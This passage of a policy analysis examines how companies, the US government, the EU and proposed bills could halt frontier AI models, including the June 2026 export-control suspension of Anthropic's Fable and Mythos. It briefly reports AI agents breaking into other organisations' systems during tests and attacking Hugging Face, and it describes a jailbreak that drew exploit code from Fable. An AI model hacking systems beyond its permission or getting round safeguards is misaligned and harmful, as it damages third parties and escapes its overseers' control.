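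The argument is strongest for dangers that arise once a model is public. If two companies can each release a model that helps people make weapons, a pause by one doesn't keep such a model off the market. The argument is much weaker for dangers inside the developer's own data centers. A company that pauses a run because its model keeps attacking other people's computers removes that danger, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's September pause was of this kind.

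The condition about being ahead is also weak in a close race, because every company can plausibly believe that another is level with it, in which case none of them has to stop.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI announced a slowdown days later. Anthropic's position is reasonable if the safeguards hold, since stopping a run with good containment achieves little. But the company was judging its own safeguards, and it had disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

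The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. Its trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, who can replace the chief executive. But the trust can't order engineers to pause a training run, and replacing a board takes much longer than most training incidents last. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. This may matter more if Anthropic goes ahead with its planned stock market listing, because new shareholders will have invested for profit.

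### A test in India without approval

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve their most capable models before anyone outside the companies used them. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had bypassed the board in late 2022. He said Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine that used GPT-4 in India, months before the model's release.

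Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some of the tests had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand. The central claim is therefore well established, since Microsoft had the most reason to deny it. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, adds that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval from an employee rather than from executives.

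The test was small, and nobody seems to have been hurt. Under the rules, as with a license, work was supposed to wait for the board's approval, but Microsoft had the model on its own computers and could start without it. A technical lock would have made the approval harder to skip. Control Room already withholds output from research jobs that lack permission, and a developer could use a similar system to keep a model from customers until its safety board had recorded a decision.

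### Assessors inside the company

AI companies have recently let outside researchers work on their premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first embedded assessors. They examine how well the company's models follow their intended goals and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. Each group agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI, uses a secure environment on site and can talk to employees. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The assessors publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

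In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but METR staff have less power. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop doing something, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR can advise either company but can't halt a training run or a release, and its unusually good access depends on the company continuing to allow it.

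That view could still be valuable. The previous section's calculations showed that a second reviewer adds little if it relies on the developer's evidence, and assessors who can question staff and examine the monitoring depend less on what executives choose to send them. Outsiders have already noticed things that OpenAI had not made public. In September, Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, though Condon noted that the company had not confirmed this. Two months later Transluce was one of the company's assessors, which gives it much better access but also a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

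### Who outside can enforce these powers?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene at OpenAI because they oversee charities and the nonprofit's directors owe a duty to its mission. Not For Private Gain explained that they could, in principle, go to court if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Senior executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of certain changes that would weaken the nonprofit's control.

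An attorney general has real power over directors, but not over models. To use it, the attorney general would have to learn that something was wrong and then persuade a judge that the directors had failed in their duty. A lawsuit might change how the committee handled the next model, but it would rarely come in time to affect the current one.

OpenAI also has a second set of promises, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with legal requirements. The company can face penalties under California law if it breaks those promises. The framework mostly covers models released to outsiders and, according to the critics, omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop further development of a model that reaches a Critical level. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. That is a fair distinction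 for a company to draw, but it leaves the promise to stop development in the document that is harder to enforce.

Anthropic has no comparable agreement with an attorney general, and in February it withdrew its promise to pause without asking anyone outside the company. The Deployment Safety Board depended on an arrangement between two businesses, and neither had much reason to sue the other. Embedded assessors can publish their findings or leave. To stop a run already under way, an outsider would need the legal authority to give the company an order, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

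## Powers governments already hold to block AI models

No US federal law requires a company to get permission before training or releasing an AI model. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market by treating access to them as an export. The European Union has a power designed for AI models, which took effect in August 2026. California and New York laws require developers to disclose how they manage risk.

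### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to export either model or to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

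Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. The license requirement worked as a halt order because it took effect immediately on a running service.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the government's and Anthropic's accounts. By the government's account, officials had tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

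Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen the jailbreak uncover a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without one. It said it had never promised perfect safeguards, and argued that no leading developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

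### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a license for particular transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment a new rule would need. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department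 had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

The weak point is the idea that a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote access to software as outside its export rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they don't already cover it.

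The government's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

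Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework at least plausible on its face. Model weights fit the export rules well, and some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter covered whole models and every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, under a rule about hostile military intelligence. The department seems to have had good authority over the weights but doubtful authority over customers' access, where the order had most of its effect.

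### How much did the government explain?

Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave different accounts of it. A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that officials acted because they feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models.

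Both descriptions can be right. In the letter, Lutnick stated the finding that the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic learned about the other reason, the jailbreak, in conversation, and on 12 June it had received only verbal evidence of it. The two reasons are connected, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak too, but Anthropic had to work out the connection itself.

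By 30 June, Anthropic had explained the cause of the controls in detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. The headline of *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing the controls as ones the department "never explained".

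The company ran these tests itself and was a party to the dispute, but the government has not published any evidence against them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models.

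According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. They may have formed that view only after 12 June, or thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Their findings are not public, so outsiders can't tell.

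A short halt could still have been reasonable, because on 12 June nobody could be sure how extensive the jailbreak was. But withdrawing Fable prevented very little if hackers could get the same help from models that remained on sale.

Politics makes the decision harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but the suspicion is very hard to dispel when one official can act against one company by private letter without publishing evidence.

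### Eighteen days without a ruling

No court or independent body reviewed the order while it was in force. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export license applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their agreement.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Whether access to a model is an export therefore remains open. A short-lived order is hard to challenge in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge decides.

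Congress asked questions but had no part in the decision. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had skipped the public notice and interagency review that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. As at Peach Bottom, the company under the order had no published test to meet before it could restart.

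An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This possible condition for ending the lockdown had nothing to do with Anthropic's conduct.

The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos's license requirement for a list of approved organisations and let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had found the safeguards against diversion appropriate. On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

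Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In the withdrawal letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments included early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff and computing power for government tests.

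The order lasted less than three weeks, but these promises have no end date. The government obtained a role in Anthropic's future releases that Congress had not given it.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that set up a gentler system. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to do two things. The first was to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

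1. ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
3. choose those partners together with the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that this could leave gaps, because a developer may decline to take part, the definition may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short. The test also concerns hacking, so it would not cover a model for being dangerous in some other way.

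Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models. A White House official later described this as barring any mandatory federal licensing, but the wording only prevents officials from using this section to create a license. Another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including Commerce's export powers, so Lutnick's letter did not contradict the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

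The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. There may be good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure. A developer outside the framework can't find out what would get its model stopped, whereas a launch company knows where the destruct lines are before liftoff.

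### The request about GPT-5.6

That June, by contrast, two White House offices approached OpenAI before release and asked it to limit the rollout of its new model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it released the model to everyone on 9 July.

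OpenAI complied reluctantly. According to Fortune (2026), the company opposed making this kind of process a "long-term default". Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

On the day before the full release, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. A week earlier, however, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

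Conner called the result a de facto licensing system. Transformer argued that the administration had created the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and acted only after release. Kessler came close to supporting this view in July, when asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

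The White House is right that OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 on the day officials asked it to wait. But critics are also right that such requests work as an informal license, because a company that has just watched a rival lose two models overnight will probably do as officials ask. An informal license lacks some of the protections of a real one. When the NRC refuses a license, it has to give reasons and the applicant can appeal, whereas a developer informally asked to wait has no official refusal to appeal.

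In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He then set up a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, which has set a December deadline on auditors, but no federal law yet requires AI companies to let auditors in.

### Who tests the models for the government?

All of these arrangements need someone in government who can tell a serious danger from a minor one. At the Commerce Department, that is CAISI's job. CAISI can test a model and report on it but can't stop its release.

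The US center for AI safety's position has weakened during 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, reported in November that the center had no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now also the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

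Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

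Ending publication of the center's tests probably does more harm than the new reporting line. If the center published them, as the reactor safeguards committee published its letters, outsiders could compare the tests with what the White House did. Now they can't check the case for stopping Fable or for letting it return.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the powers that Lutnick had to improvise. They apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the Act has stricter duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules in stages:

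1. It asks the developer for documents and information, sometimes after an informal dialogue.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has found. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
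4. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A panel of independent scientists can also trigger the process by alerting the Commission to a dangerous model. The developer has a right to be heard, can offer binding commitments to end the matter, and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic had none of these protections in writing when it received Lutnick's letter. Because the EU procedure involves requests, evaluations and hearings, it is unlikely to remove a model quickly.

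The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over incidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing them, and this requirement would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission would have the strongest case if an incident involved a model already on sale in the EU, because the exemption would no longer cover that model.

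The Commission may soon test the argument. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

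Neither law lets the state stop a model, because neither requires a license that the state could refuse or lets an official order a halt. A state can fine a developer that conceals an incident, but the model can stay on sale in the meantime. The laws help to stop a model mainly by providing information that might give a regulator elsewhere a reason to act. That information arrives late if the developer is slow to notice a problem, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face attack.

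### Could any of them stop a training run?

The table applies the five questions from the first section to the three powers that could affect a model's release.

| Question | US export control letter | US voluntary framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The department's own finding of a risk, with no published threshold | A classified measure of hacking ability | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk found in an evaluation |
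| What is the default? | The model stays available until a letter arrives, then waits for a license | The release goes ahead | The model stays available |
| Who carries out the stop? | The developer | The developer, if it agrees | The developer |
| Who can override it? | The president or a court | No override needed | The EU's courts |
| Who can dismiss the overseer? | The president | The president | The Commission's president can remove a commissioner, and the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission |

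All three were written with the spread or sale of a model in mind, and they fit a training run badly.

An export control letter comes closest. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, and Commerce could presumably send a similar letter about a model still in training. Its authority would be stronger in that case because staff who handle the weights receive something that fits the export rules. Mayer Brown warned that a broad reading could require licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems. A developer that suddenly lost those people might have to pause, but citizens and permanent residents could lawfully continue the run. Rozenshtein also pointed out that a ban might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

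The trigger is also wrong, because Commerce would have to find a risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the technology. A model that deceives its testers or escapes onto the internet during training may be very dangerous without creating that risk.

The voluntary framework covers models in development only as far as developers choose to discuss them. The European Commission could fine a developer for neglecting risks that arise during development, if courts accept its reading of the research exemption. It could also restrict the company's released models if they broke the rules, which would put pressure on a company that wanted European customers. But it has no clear power to order a developer to stop a training run in an American data center, and it would have little leverage if the developer never sold the resulting model in Europe.

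## Bills that would let regulators block AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stretched an export rule to take two AI models off the market. Since then, members of Congress have drafted several bills that would give officials a power to block models that is written specifically for AI. None is law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The sponsors will probably have to start again in the new Congress, using these texts as first drafts.

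The table compares what each proposal would let someone stop. The first three entries follow Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. A dash marks an unconfirmed point. "Court review" means only the general right companies usually have to challenge a federal agency's order in court.

| Proposal and status | Who decides | Trigger | Default | Stage reached | Appeal | Start date |
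|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, introduced in the Senate on 3 December | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Release waits for approval | Release | Court review | — |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet federal standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Testing comes first; the effect of silence after that is unconfirmed | Internal deployment and release; growth limits could also reach training | Court review | Emergency orders almost at once, most other powers after 18 months |
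| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A dangerous model, with no binding federal standard | The model goes ahead unless blocked | Release | Court review | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House on 23 July | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | The model keeps running | Systems already running | Court review | — |
| Anthropic's draft, a company proposal | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | The model stays available | Release and use | A federal appeals court | — |

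### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only bill in the table that would clearly create a license. A developer could not release an advanced model until the new regulator approved it. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would test the models. In September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require all the companies to have them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Targeted News Service, a press release distributor, carried the announcement of the bill on 3 December.

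Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is fair, but a licensing regulator would at least have to issue refusals that developers could appeal.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed something similar in 2025. Under their bill, the Energy Department would run a testing programme, and a developer could not sell an advanced system across state lines until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). One stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is to give Congress the test data it needs to design later regulation. The department would therefore have decided which models could be sold while it was still working out what to test for.

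A license that applies only at release would not have covered the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### A power to block without a standard

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives introduced the oversight provisions as a separate bill seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored this first version, H.R. 9925, and Trahan, a Democrat, was an original cosponsor. Its main duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties vary with the size of the developer.

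The July version would have let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, but it would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those of California and New York. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would also override so many state laws.

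Trahan's revision keeps the power to block models and leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a dangerous model but would have no settled threshold for deciding when a model is too dangerous. The NRC had the same problem at Davis-Besse. A developer facing a block could dispute both the threshold and whether its model exceeded it.

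Supporters see an advantage in leaving the standards open. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He preferred a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But competition could reward the least rigorous verifiers. The July bill addressed this risk by setting standards for evaluators and requiring them, rather than the models, to be licensed.

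### Government evaluators and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would start oversight earlier, with government evaluators working inside AI companies and testing models before internal deployment as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, but have not introduced a bill.

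Hashim and colleagues describe a power to block a release, which may not mean that every release needs approval. If developers could release a tested model unless the Secretary objected, the system would work like the 1938 drug law rather than like licensing. The sponsors still have time to decide whether to require approval.

The evaluators would have a legal right to be there, whereas METR's staff work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. But evaluators with access can still miss a danger, as the NRC's resident inspector at Davis-Besse did.

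The draft is also the first bill to directly address the speed of AI development. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Both powers respond to concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human help.

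This proposal offers the clearest way in the table to stop a training run before it starts. If CAISI let each company at most double the computation in its largest run each year, a company planning a run four times as large as last year's would have to shrink it or wait. Inspectors could check the amount of computation fairly easily from the number of chips and the hours they ran. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so the limit would restrain capabilities less each year.

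A limit on capabilities would track the danger more closely but be harder to apply. A developer can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has at least partly trained it, so CAISI would have to require tests during training and a halt if scores rose too fast. CAISI would also need an agreed scale for measuring capabilities. Launch companies disagreed for years about how to calculate a single average under the FAA's abort rules, even though rocket debris is much easier to measure than an AI model's abilities.

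Most of these powers would begin 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it in February 2027, they would start in August 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, so the limits could take effect after the growth they were meant to slow. Regulators need time to write standards and hire evaluators, but a temporary limit on computation would need less preparation and could start sooner.

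### Orders for an emergency

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the authority to issue emergency orders halting AI models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted" authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties for violations.

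The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers only emergencies. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. The department could also restrict a model without shutting it down entirely, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

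Despite its name, the bill would let the regulator order a halt rather than carry out the termination itself, because the company would operate the switch. Requiring companies to have a switch may prove more useful than the power to order its use. Rocket ranges similarly required launch companies to fit command receivers, and OpenAI built Control Room only after several failures of its own. But the requirement would achieve little if nobody tested the switch.

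Emergency powers are also useful only once someone notices the emergency. Homeland Security, however broad its authority, could not have known which company to send an order to until OpenAI realised that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

California may create an emergency power of its own. On 18 November the state published recommendations for stronger oversight and mandatory, state-set safety standards. These go well beyond SB 53, under which no official can stop a model, but they have no legal force until the legislature acts. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI pointed out that both the Californian and the federal proposals would allow emergency shutdowns without defining the trigger, and asked whether anyone had tested the shutdown procedures.

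The criticism is fair, though no legislature could list every emergency. A law could describe what kinds of evidence would be enough, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's computers, and leave officials some discretion for cases nobody foresaw. It could also require companies to practise a shutdown.

### The Senate's unfinished plans

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September 2026 that senators might introduce a bill backed by both parties within days. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The bill was apparently still a draft in mid-October. Reporters attributed it to the majority leader, John Thune, and Senators Amy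 Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

In a letter of 16 September published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked senators for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. In December, Hashim and colleagues compared three bills that all leave stronger state laws in place, and called this "a remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable.

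Another Senate bill, blocked that September, would have created an AI safety board with access to models 45 days before release. As described, the board would have had time to find problems and warn others, but no power to block a release. To have a veto, it would also need a rule requiring its approval before release or the authority to order a halt. Without either, a developer could release a model despite an alarming report from the board.

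Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a more drastic bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Under a ban, officials would not need to weigh the risks of each superintelligent system, but they would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent, preferably before those systems were built.

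### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, the company the government stopped in June, has written its own proposal. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the proposal in Congress.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. The procedure would have several steps:

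1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay for this if the payment doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind reports it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. Commerce asks the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and makes its own detailed case.
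4. A judge decides without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). That would appear to rule out another order like Lutnick's.

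Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as a version of proposals the company had been promoting since June, calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The company has a good reason to want a judge involved, since no court ruled on the June order.

Critics think Anthropic has overcorrected. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Evaluators could also certify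 themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the judge must weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. This is the weaker of the criticisms, because Commerce would already have shown a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage before the judge considered the harm of blocking the model.

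The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. In an earlier example, a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster justified pausing a training run for a week. A judge might reasonably find that a disaster this unlikely is not imminent, and let the run continue.

The draft also differs from the NRC's procedure in that an AI model would stay on until Commerce won in court, whereas the NRC can keep a reactor shut down while its owner contests the order. Federal judges can act within a day in an emergency, so the delay might be short if the evidence was ready. The delay would matter more if the government had a serious warning but needed to stop the model to investigate, as the NRC needed to stop Davis-Besse.

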